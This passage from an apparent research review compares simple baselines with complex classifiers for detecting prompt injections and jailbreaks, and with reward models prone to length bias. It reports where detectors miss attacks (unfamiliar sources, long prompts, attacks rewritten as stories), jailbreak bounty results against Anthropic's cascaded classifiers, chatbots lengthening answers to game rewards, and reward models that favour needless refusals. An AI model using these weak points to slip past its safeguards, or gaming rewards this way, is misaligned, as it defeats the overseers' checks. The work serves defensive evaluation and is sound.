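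The judge's poor result on injections depended heavily on its instructions. In a separate injection test of four versions of the judge, detection ranged from 11.0% with 1.4% false alarms to 93.0% with 18.9%. A version with three worked examples caught 46.0% of injections with 3.5% false alarms, while the probe caught 68.2% at about the same false-alarm rate. The probe's lead over this version was 22 points, compared with 58 points in the main table, although the two tests used different sets of prompts. A stronger language model might narrow the lead further.

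### The missing word-count baseline

The simplest baseline in Fomin's study labels a prompt by whether its activations are closer to the average for harmful or harmless examples. It was 76.0% accurate on held-out datasets, compared with 81.8% for the probe. A small neural network on the same activations was 80.1% accurate, but its AUROC was well below the probe's (0.841 compared with 0.912). So the neural network, the most complex of the three, did not generalise best. All three need a large language model to produce the activations, and Fomin did not test a word-count classifier.

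As with the probes that Wang and colleagues tested on unseen datasets, this leaves open whether the activations are worth the computation. If a TF-IDF classifier's score fell from 0.98 to 0.90 on the same datasets, a company would gain little by running an 8-billion-parameter model just for the probe. If the score fell to 0.75, the probe would be much easier to justify. The datasets and Fomin's code are public, so testing this would take fairly little work.

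### Released detectors on three benchmarks

Released detectors can also depend on the kind of text they were trained on. *Passing the Test You Trained On* compared the rankings of fifteen detectors on AgentDojo, on simulated customer-service tools and on BIPIA, which hides injections in emails, tables and coding answers. It used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For detection at a 1% false-alarm rate, tau was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between AgentDojo and the customer-service tools.

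PIGuard came first on BIPIA, catching 95.1% of attacks, but caught 2.1% on AgentDojo. Its training data contained 1,116 full BIPIA examples. These included none of the attacks in the BIPIA test, but the test attacks came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of documents.

PIGuard had also been trained on 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, as short standalone prompts. When all 62 were placed in customer-service tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Training on an attack's wording showed no benefit once the surrounding text changed, though nine attacks are too few to rule out a small benefit.

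False alarms were more predictable. Ranking the detectors by false alarms gave similar orders on the two agent benchmarks, with a rank correlation (tau) of 0.67. The study didn't include a word-count classifier, so it doesn't show whether a simpler method would have transferred better.

### TF-IDF on three unfamiliar test sets

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda trained a TF-IDF classifier, a logistic regression on sentence embeddings, and two fine-tuned transformers related to BERT (RoBERTa and DeBERTa). The training set had only 694 prompts from three sources. They used another 149 prompts to choose each classifier's threshold and 149 more for testing, and repeated the experiment with three random splits.

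Each cell gives the macro F1 and then the AUROC, averaged over the three splits:

| Test set | TF-IDF | Embeddings | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts from familiar sources | 0.595 / 0.896 | 0.830 / 0.933 | 0.954 / 0.982 | 0.935 / 0.986 |
| HarmBench requests and Alpaca instructions | 0.496 / 0.673 | 0.717 / 0.828 | 0.748 / 0.868 | 0.753 / 0.854 |
| Injections and harmless look-alikes | 0.808 / 0.923 | 0.615 / 0.647 | 0.636 / 0.834 | 0.731 / 0.878 |
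| Qualifire injection benchmark | 0.673 / 0.743 | 0.715 / 0.803 | 0.643 / 0.840 | 0.637 / 0.815 |

TF-IDF did badly on familiar sources partly because of its threshold. It classified about 60% of the test prompts correctly, but 73% of them were attacks, so labelling every prompt an attack would have been more accurate. Its AUROC was much better, at 0.896. In hindsight, a threshold that flagged four of the 40 harmless test prompts would have raised its macro F1 to about 0.72.

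On HarmBench, TF-IDF also ranked prompts poorly. The small training set may be one reason, since a word-count classifier, unlike a pretrained model, cannot use words absent from its training data.

The look-alikes are harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks, such as "ignore". TF-IDF did best there on both measures, but its lead is uncertain. Its macro F1 was 0.077 higher than DeBERTa's, and each score had a standard deviation of nearly 0.06 across splits. At a 5% false-alarm rate, DeBERTa caught an average of 60.0% of attacks and TF-IDF caught 54.5%, but DeBERTa's rate had a standard deviation of 36.9 points.

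The same test shows a risk of keyword rules. When Akinrele and Gowda added a few handmade flags for typical attack phrases to the TF-IDF classifier, its AUROC rose from 0.896 to 0.920 on familiar sources but fell from 0.923 to 0.778 on the set with look-alikes.

New datasets can also contain new shortcuts. In two of the three unfamiliar test sets, all the attacks came from one source and all the harmless prompts from another, so an accidental difference between the sources, perhaps in length or punctuation, could help or hurt a classifier. In the third, Qualifire supplied both kinds of prompt, and TF-IDF had the lowest AUROC of the four methods.

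### Do simple methods lose more?

The answer from these tests depends on the measure. The next table compares each method's score on familiar sources with its average over the three unfamiliar test sets:

| Method | AUROC | Detection at 5% false alarms | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.896 → 0.780 | 62.5% → 32.6% | 0.595 → 0.659 |
| Embeddings | 0.933 → 0.759 | 71.4% → 24.9% | 0.830 → 0.682 |
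| RoBERTa | 0.982 → 0.847 | 95.7% → 41.3% | 0.954 → 0.676 |
| DeBERTa | 0.986 → 0.849 | 94.5% → 47.1% | 0.935 → 0.707 |

On unfamiliar data, TF-IDF's AUROC fell by 12 points and the transformers' fell by 13 to 14, but the transformers still scored about 7 points higher. TF-IDF's macro F1 rose on unfamiliar data, almost to RoBERTa's level. Much of that rise came from TF-IDF's threshold having worked poorly on familiar sources, and the mix of attacks and harmless prompts also changed.

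Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with far more training data in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*. They used 18 datasets to train a random forest on single words and to fine-tune three transformers, then tested all four models on nine other datasets with a total of 376 malicious and 10,327 harmless prompts. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and detection rates.

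| Classifier | AUROC | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.99 → 0.951 | 61.8% → 39.6% | 0.06% → 0.02% |
| BERT | 0.994 → 0.945 | 91.7% → 74.7% | 0.5% → 3.1% |
| GPT-2 | 0.994 → 0.969 | 85.9% → 75.5% | 0.3% → 1.2% |
| DeBERTa | 0.996 → 0.976 | 96.3% → 91.0% | 0.4% → 2.9% |

Zizzo and colleagues conclude that the random forest did not generalise well, and at its original threshold it missed most of the new attacks. But it flagged only about two harmless prompts, while BERT flagged more than 300. Its AUROC was slightly higher than BERT's, so with a lower threshold it might have caught about as many attacks as BERT at the same false-alarm rate. DeBERTa and GPT-2 lost less AUROC than the random forest and still had higher AUROCs on the new data.

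The new attacks may have been fairly easy to detect, because up to 97 of them came from two collections of role-play jailbreaks, a type already in the training data.

Thresholds transfer badly for complex detectors too. In Fomin's tests, the best threshold for the probe ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the held-out dataset. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set thresholds for three released transformer detectors to target a 1% false alarm rate on one dataset, then used the same thresholds on other kinds of attack. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. The missed attacks had an average score of about 0.01 or less, so a slightly lower threshold would not have caught most of them.

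Training on every source does not fully solve the problem. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, evaluated a detector on 16 datasets with a shared threshold and used leave-one-dataset-out tests as a routine check. In ordinary cross-validation, the detector's F1 on 125 BIPIA prompts was 80.2% with the shared threshold. A threshold chosen for BIPIA raised it to 91.9% with no false alarms.

Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate is the best guide for a company that can reset the threshold on its own harmless traffic. By that measure, fine-tuned transformers usually still detected more attacks than word-count classifiers. The gap may be much larger for a company that has to keep the original threshold. At that threshold, the random forest missed most new attacks, and the TF-IDF filter for tool outputs missed most attacks in new AgentDojo applications. One likely reason is that unfamiliar attacks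 contain fewer of the words these classifiers learned to associate with attacks, so the attacks score below the old threshold.

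## Reward models against length and other simple rules

A reward model only has to give the better of two responses the higher score, so it needs no threshold, and researchers can compare it directly with a rule such as "choose the longer response" on the same pairs. That rule beats guessing on many preference datasets. In one experiment, using length as the reward improved a chatbot about as much as using a trained reward model.

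### How a reward model learns and how researchers judge it

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most common design is a language model with a small linear layer on top. The model reads a prompt and a response, and the layer turns the activations at the last token into a single score, r. For each training pair, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred response) − r(other response)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t)

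This is the Bradley-Terry loss, named after two statisticians who studied paired comparisons in 1952. For example, the two answers about boiling eggs from the first section have scores of 1.8 and 0.4. The loss is 0.22 if people preferred the first answer and 1.62 if they preferred the second. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs.

A reward model can lower its training loss by using any cue that tends to accompany preferred responses, even if the cue is unrelated to quality. Suppose the longer response wins in 58% of pairs. A model that used only which response was longer would do best by scoring the longer one log(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32, higher. This would reduce the average loss to 0.680, from 0.693 when both responses get the same score. The best bonus for length on such data is therefore small, but reward models often learn a much stronger link between length and score.

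Researchers can measure a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, or they can use it to select a chatbot's responses or train the chatbot, then judge the results. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot writes N responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, often with an algorithm called PPO, training adjusts the chatbot's weights so that its responses earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original chatbot.

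*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of reward models for text about images, reports that higher accuracy on pairs does not always mean better best-of-N selection. Retraining on checked outputs from the model being improved led to better captions but lower benchmark accuracy.

### What the length rule scores

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset of conversations from Anthropic in which the longer response was preferred in 58% of test pairs, so a rule that always chooses the longer response is 58% accurate. A reward model with 65% accuracy on these pairs would be 15 points better than random guessing but only 7 points better than the rule.

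Even with that same 7-point lead, two models could behave very differently. One might be right 65% of the time whichever response is longer. Another might also be right 65% of the time overall, but 85% when the longer response is better and 37%, worse than chance, when the shorter one is. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for the two kinds of pair.

Zhao and colleagues did this for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. The first row and last column below are calculated from the definition of the rule and the published figures:

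| Method | All pairs | Longer response preferred | Shorter response preferred | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the longer | 58% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Standard reward model | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% | 64.2% |
| Fixed penalty per token | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% | 65.6% |
| ODIN | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% | 66.8% |
| FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.7% |

The standard model was slightly worse than guessing when people preferred the shorter response. ODIN has separate outputs for length and quality. FiMi-RM, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, first fits a curve to show how the score depends on length, then trains the reward model to give scores unrelated to that curve. Its overall accuracy is less than a percentage point above the standard model's, but is far more even between pairs where people preferred the shorter response and pairs where they preferred the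 longer one. Averaging the accuracies on the two kinds of pair shows the improvement more clearly, because the length rule then gets exactly 50% however unbalanced the dataset is.

FiMi-RM also selected better responses in best-of-8 selection with Gemma. Its selections beat the original chatbot's responses 66.7% of the time, compared with 62.9% for the standard reward model, and averaged 123 tokens instead of 179. GPT-4 judged the responses, and the win rates are corrected for its bias toward long answers.

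The fixed penalty per token, the simplest of the three corrections, scored 62.7% on the same test, no better than the standard model. A tuned version might have done better. The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, so with a fixed rate per token, the total penalty keeps growing after the bias has stopped growing. A penalty that stopped growing at 100 tokens would be nearly as simple, but the comparison did not include one.

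Zhao and colleagues point out that some preference for length may also be correct, because people often like more detailed answers and sometimes ask for them.

### When length alone was the reward

The most influential study of length in reward models is *A Long Way to Go* (2023). Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model based on Llama-7B for each of three datasets, then used each model with PPO to improve a chatbot. The WebGPT dataset contains people's choices between answers to questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both a good response and a deliberately worse one.

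| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of choosing the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Average response before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after PPO with length as the reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
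| Win rate of the longest of eight responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

To find the share of the reward increase not due to length, they grouped responses from before and after PPO by length, in 20-token ranges, and measured how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among responses of similar length. The estimate is rough for WebGPT and Stack because few responses from before PPO were as long as those after it. When they repeated the test with a stronger penalty for drifting from the original chatbot, the shares were 15%, 57% and 19%. Stack's share may be the highest because its responses were already close to the length limit, so PPO could not lengthen them much.

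Singhal and colleagues then removed the reward model and rewarded length alone:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The target length for WebGPT was 156 tokens, so a response of that length earned a reward of 1, while responses of 78 or 234 tokens earned 0.5. The target for each dataset was chosen to make responses longer without letting them become too long, so this baseline had at least some tuning.

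The table shows win rates against the original chatbot, as judged by language models in place of people. The length reward did about as well as the reward model on all three datasets. Each test had only 500 prompts, so differences of one or two points mean little. The reward models were 6 to 17 points more accurate than the length rule on the preference pairs, but the extra accuracy did not produce a better chatbot as measured by win rate.

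The judges may have favoured long answers, but that cannot fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the chatbot trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons. Picking the longest of eight responses gave an average of 141 tokens but won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the original model led the chatbot to add useful description instead of padding its answers with repetition. Without the penalty, the win rates fell to 53%, 58% and 51%.

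### Attempts to remove the length bias

Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to PPO. Rescaling the rewards worked best on WebGPT, where it cut the average response from 230 tokens to 128 and won 49% of comparisons with standard PPO. On Stack and RLCD, every modified version that trained successfully did significantly worse than standard PPO. Subtracting a length penalty or leaving out long responses often stopped the reward from rising. In every successful run, responses were still longer than before PPO.

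Changing the reward model's training data had larger but less consistent effects. One method, balancing, removed pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each difference in length. On Stack, the resulting chatbot wrote shorter answers than the original (148 tokens versus 203) and beat the standard PPO version 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, below the 55.7% from always choosing the longer response. On RLCD, balancing barely reduced the correlation between length and score, from 0.67 to 0.62.

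The same study also tracked individual pairs during training. The reward models remained unsure about most pairs, and when they were confident, they mostly followed length, even when this led to the wrong answer. This suggests that the models learned little beyond length from much of the data, at least with the model sizes and training methods of 2023.

### Newer reward models on RM-Bench

RM-Bench, a benchmark with 1,327 prompts, tests for this bias. Each correct and incorrect response comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. In "Easy" pairs, the correct response is more elaborate. In "Normal" pairs the styles match, and in "Hard" pairs the incorrect response is more elaborate. A rule that always chose the more elaborate response would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard.

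*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) collects published scores for many reward models. Nine older models scored between 42% and 63% on Hard pairs, so several chose the wrong answer more often than the right one. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model whose developers put far more work into selecting its training pairs, scored 86.5%. A version trained on 40 million pairs scored 93.5% on Hard pairs and 97.6% on Easy pairs. No rule based on length or formatting could do well on both, so the best current reward models do much better than the length rule across the two sets.

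A check on newly written responses supports this. In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B to choose among five responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The model chose the longest response for 30.8% of prompts, and the correlation between length and score was 0.31. Yin and colleagues conclude that length was not the main factor.

The 30.8% still shows some preference for length, because random choice would pick the longest of five responses 20% of the time. It also measures a reward model's choices rather than people's, and that model was among the least biased on RM-Bench. All five responses came from the same language model and averaged about 1,300 tokens. The highest-scoring responses were only 7.5% longer than the lowest-scoring ones, so length may have had little opportunity to affect the choice, and a test on responses that differed more in length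 could give a different result.

### A length-only correction without tuning

Wang, Donoway and Murfet also tested a way to reduce the bias without collecting new data. Their method, patterning, estimates how each training pair affects the reward model's loss on Easy, Normal and Hard pairs, then gives the pairs new weights and retrains the model. The new weights tended to be lower when the preferred response was longer. To see whether length could explain the whole effect, they trained another model with weights based only on the difference in word count. The table shows changes in percentage points from the standard model, in a single run:

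| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterning | −13.6 | −1.3 | +12.2 | −1.5 |
| Length only | −41.3 | −3.3 | +30.0 | −9.4 |

RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark of general quality. The length-only model's accuracy on Easy pairs fell 41 points to 46.3%, below its 72.0% on Hard pairs. It had switched from favoring elaborate responses to penalizing them.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet state that they did not tune the length-only baseline, which patterning appears to beat decisively, and that a different strength might give a better trade-off. They set the baseline's strength with a formula based on patterning's weights. For patterning, they tried many targets and strengths, and consulted both benchmarks when choosing among them.

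The formula made the correction very strong because it gives a negative weight to many pairs in which the preferred response is moderately longer than usual. The study swaps the labels of pairs with negative weights, so the model would have learned from those pairs that the longer response was worse. Patterning swapped the labels of only 5.3% of pairs.

If the effects of a length-only correction were proportional to its strength, a version weak enough to match patterning's 12.2-point gain on Hard pairs would lose about 17 points on Easy pairs and 4 on RewardBench 2. Patterning's lead would then shrink from 28 points to about 3 on Easy pairs, and from 8 to about 2 on RewardBench 2. The true effects may not be proportional, and differences of 2 or 3 points in a single run could be chance.

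The experiment shows that one strong length-only correction works badly. Testing whether patterning beats a tuned length-only correction would require retraining the model once at each of several correction strengths. That would take much less compute than patterning, which needed about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors to calculate its weights. Patterning also had the advantage of using RM-Bench both to set its weights and to measure the result.

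Length can be a useful cue in safety data. In one group of Easy pairs, the prompt sounds alarming but is harmless, so the correct response is an answer instead of a refusal. Over five runs, patterning cut accuracy on this group by 44 points. Refusals are usually short, so a model that learns to score long responses lower may start to score unnecessary refusals higher. Wang, Donoway and Murfet found 2,112 training pairs in which a long answer was preferred to a short refusal. Restoring these pairs to their normal weight reduced the drop in accuracy from 44 points to 13.

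### Word overlap, missing prompts and linear heads

*BLEUBERI* (2025) tested a more informative simple reward. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts how many of a response's words and short phrases also occur in a reference answer. On creative tasks, 7-billion-parameter models scored 66.7 when trained with BLEU as the reward, 67.2 when trained with a reward model, and 60.4 when trained only to imitate reference answers. Other overlap measures gave comparable results. Random rewards produced no meaningful gain in general instruction following, so the improvement did not come from reinforcement learning alone.

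BLEU takes almost no computation, but it needs a good reference answer for every training prompt. Much of the useful information comes from the writer of that reference, which may be a stronger language model. A reward model can score responses to prompts that have no reference. BLEU also gives lower scores to responses that are much shorter than the reference or contain a lot of extra text, so it partly works as a length target like the one Singhal and colleagues used. Comparing BLEU with a reward based only on matching the reference's length would show how much matching its words contributes.

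Another simple baseline is a reward model that is not given the prompt, much like the content-free baselines for detectors. If it matched a normal reward model on a benchmark, the benchmark would be measuring general style instead of good answers to particular questions. Direct tests seem to be rare, but Singhal and colleagues ran a relevant experiment. They added training pairs in which a rejected answer to the right question was ranked above a preferred answer to a different question, so the reward model had to use the prompt. The correlation between length and score fell on all three datasets, from 0.72 to 0.35 on WebGPT, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The standard reward models had probably been making too little use of the prompt.

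A linear head on a frozen language model is the reward-model version of a linear probe. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) compared one with full fine-tuning on 8,000 training pairs:

| Reward model | Familiar data | HHH Alignment (unfamiliar) | MT Bench (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head, frozen model | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
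| Full fine-tuning with the proposed method | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning beat the linear head by 4 points on familiar data, lost to it by almost 4 on one unfamiliar test and tied with it on the other. The proposed method, which limits how much fine-tuning can change the model's internal representations, won on all three. Ordinary fine-tuning can overtake the linear head when there is much more training data, according to the study.

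*Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) extends the linear approach with SWIFT, a reward model that uses the activations from every layer at each token to calculate a reward and a weight for that token. The final score is the weighted average of the token rewards. For a language model with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, SWIFT would have about 262,000 parameters, compared with billions in a typical reward model. Because the score is an average rather than a sum, a response does not score higher just for having more tokens, although the activations may still contain information about length.

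### How other benchmarks handle length and style

*RMGAP* (2026) controls for style by changing the prompt. It takes four responses in different styles and has a language model write a prompt to suit each one. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery goes with a terse, formal response, and a request to explain it to teenagers at a safety workshop goes with a long, casual one. Each response is the right choice for only one of the four prompts, so a rule that ignores the prompt can do no better than chance.

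Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which did well on RM-Bench, scored 68.0% on RMGAP. The Qwen3-8B version scored 70.0%, although it had been 16 points behind on RM-Bench's Hard pairs. A reward model can apparently learn to ignore length when it is irrelevant without learning to recognise whether a user wants a short or long answer.

Controlling for length also leaves other biases. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favour responses written by the language model they were built from, or by others in its family. A reward model's score could therefore depend on which models wrote the benchmark's responses.

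Some new benchmarks keep the difference in length between preferred and rejected responses. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on long answers, usually by asking them to pick the best of four. Its preferred responses average 3,208 tokens and its rejected ones 2,741. In percentage terms, the gap is widest for answers based on retrieved documents, where the preferred responses are 55% longer (995 tokens compared with 640), and narrowest for mathematical reasoning, at 5% (6,182 compared with 5,878). Huang and colleagues argue that the gap need not be a bias, because detail matters in long answers and longer ones often contain more useful information.

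That may be true, but language models chose the preferred responses in every category except reasoning, and they may have chosen some responses just because they were longer. We also can't calculate a length rule's score from average lengths, because a few very long responses can raise an average. On the best-of-four questions, guessing would score 25%, and the length rule's score would be the share of questions where the preferred response is the longest.

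## What developers of deployed classifiers report about cheap methods

A company that screens live traffic pays for every check, so it often runs a cheap classifier on everything and an expensive one only on suspicious cases. In this arrangement, called a cascade, the cheap method is part of the product, and the useful comparison is how many more attacks the expensive classifier catches for the same money. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published evidence on this from their own systems, and in both cases the cheap method is a probe.

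### Anthropic's first classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) described two classifiers that guard Anthropic's Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the response as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Both are language models fine-tuned on examples that another language model wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

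Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a real product.

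A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, caused about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. It increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, it blocked about 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the chat model alone.

Sharma and colleagues also compared their fine-tuned classifiers with three versions of a prompted classifier, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet received instructions, and sometimes examples, but no extra training. The fine-tuned classifiers, which used a smaller model, blocked more attacks, refused fewer harmless conversations and cost less. The paper left open whether methods based on a model's activations, such as linear probes, could do as well as fine-tuning.

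### A linear probe against fine-tuned classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a linear probe on activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. They compared it with two separate fine-tuned language models, one based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other about a third of that size. The test used about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get information about weapons, none of whom had contributed to the training data. They set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

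About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe, which did better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the one based on Haiku.

An attack counted as successful only if the response was harmful and the probe failed to flag it, so the 98.6% of attacks that failed may include some that the probe didn't flag but that produced harmless responses. In a sample of attacks from the 2025 study, only about 14% succeeded even without classifiers, probably because many attackers had changed the meaning of the question. If a similar share would have succeeded here without the probe, the probe missed about one harmful response in ten.

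Cunningham and colleagues use Google's open Gemma models to illustrate how little computation a probe adds. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

The linear probe needed tuning to perform this well. Cunningham and colleagues averaged its scores over 16 consecutive tokens and trained it with a loss that gives most weight to the highest-scoring tokens, so the harmless opening of a harmful response has little influence on training. Without either change, more attacks succeeded, and using fewer layers also made the probe worse. The fine-tuned classifiers would probably have looked better if they had been compared with an ordinary single-layer probe.

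The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other two classifiers, although all three had the same refusal rate on WildChat. If Cunningham and colleagues had matched the refusal rates on scientific requests instead, the probe would have needed a higher threshold and would have let more attacks through.

Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked substantially better than using either alone. Their rankings of the attacks were less similar than those of the two fine-tuned classifiers, which suggests that their errors are more independent. Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks would both miss only 1% if their errors were independent, but 10% if their errors were identical. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for the average on the test data, which inflates the combination's measured performance, but equal weights did nearly as well.

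A word-count classifier might also make different errors from a language model, and it would take even less compute. In *MIPIAD*, adding TF-IDF to a neural detector of prompt injections improved its score. Cunningham and colleagues did not try this combination.

### What a cascade costs

A cascade's average cost per exchange depends on how much traffic the first stage escalates to the second:

cost = cost of first stage + share escalated × cost of second stage

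Anthropic's first cascade used the smaller classifier, which needs about a third as much compute per exchange as the Haiku classifier, and escalated about 10% of traffic. Its next system used a probe and escalated about 5.5%.

| Arrangement | First stage | Second stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku classifier on everything | none | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Smaller classifier, then Haiku | 333,000 | 100,000 | 433,000 |
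| Probe, then Haiku | almost 0 | 55,000 | 55,000 |

The first cascade uses 77% of its compute on the first stage, so escalating fewer inputs would reduce the total only a little. Replacing that stage with a probe cuts total compute by a factor of about eight, which matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

Without a probe, the company could spend the same 55,000 units running the Haiku classifier on a random 5.5% of exchanges, which would catch at most about 5.5% of attacks. At equal cost, the cheap probe therefore accounts for most of the detection, because it selects which exchanges the classifier checks.

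The first stage also limits what the cascade can catch. If the probe escalates 95% of attacks and the second stage catches 90% of those, the whole system catches 85.5%. A better second stage could raise that to 95% at most.

A cascade can save less compute on live traffic than in a test. On the 7,000 exchanges, a cascade beat the Haiku classifier alone with a hundredth of the compute, so it escalated only about 1% of traffic. With 5.5% escalated, as in the live system, the saving is about 18-fold. Cunningham and colleagues also report a 40-fold saving relative to an older classifier, but just updating that classifier cut compute by a factor of three.

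### What the paid attackers found

Anthropic paid people to attack four successive designs. The table shows the number of serious jailbreaks, meaning attacks that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Compute is relative to the first design.

| Design | Compute | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
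| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Smaller classifier, then Haiku | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then Haiku | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The last design clearly uses much less compute than the first, but it is less certain to be more secure, because attackers found so few serious jailbreaks. If the two designs were equally vulnerable, attackers making 198,000 attempts against the last one would find 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. The designs also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards between rounds.

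The paper's summary compares the last design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. A fairer baseline is Anthropic's newer version of the 2025 design, which refused 0.073% of requests. Both designs between that version and the last one refused less than the last one. Neither 0.05% nor 0.073% is strictly a false-alarm rate, because some refused requests may have been harmful.

Refusal rates also depend on how cautious a company wants to be. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the company is temporarily using a wider safety margin against cybersecurity jailbreaks while it works to reduce its classifiers' false alarms.

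Scores on fixed tests overstate how well a classifier resists attackers who adapt to it. Results also depend on who attacks. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third design, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The comparison between the probe and the fine-tuned classifiers used a fixed set of past attacks, which nobody had designed to fool the probe. The 198,000 later attempts are better evidence of how well the probe resists adaptive attackers, although they tested it together with the Haiku classifier.

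### Probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes on prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard to classify because they resemble legitimate requests from security staff. The probes read activations from a middle layer of the chat model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers compared them with Flash itself, the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Flash Lite, each prompted to act as a classifier.

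The last column is a weighted average of error rates on nine test sets, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count most.

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 13.4% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
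| Selected probe | 0.7% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 55.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Linear probe | 1.1% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |

The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests came close to Flash and Pro and beat Flash Lite, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of running Flash. It is a small neural network, so it is more complex than a linear probe. Kramár and colleagues write at one point that a closely related probe outperformed all the language models, but that probe's error was 2.50%, higher than Flash's and Pro's.

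The ranking depends on the weight given to missed attacks. When Kramár and colleagues also scored the methods with missed attacks counting a fifth as much, the selected probe had an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. They had used those weights earlier and dropped them because the resulting thresholds let too many attacks through.

The paper states that a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, but the totals in its main results fit a ratio of 25 to 1. At the stated ratio, the selected probe would still rank between Pro and Flash Lite.

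### Why long prompts defeated the simpler probes

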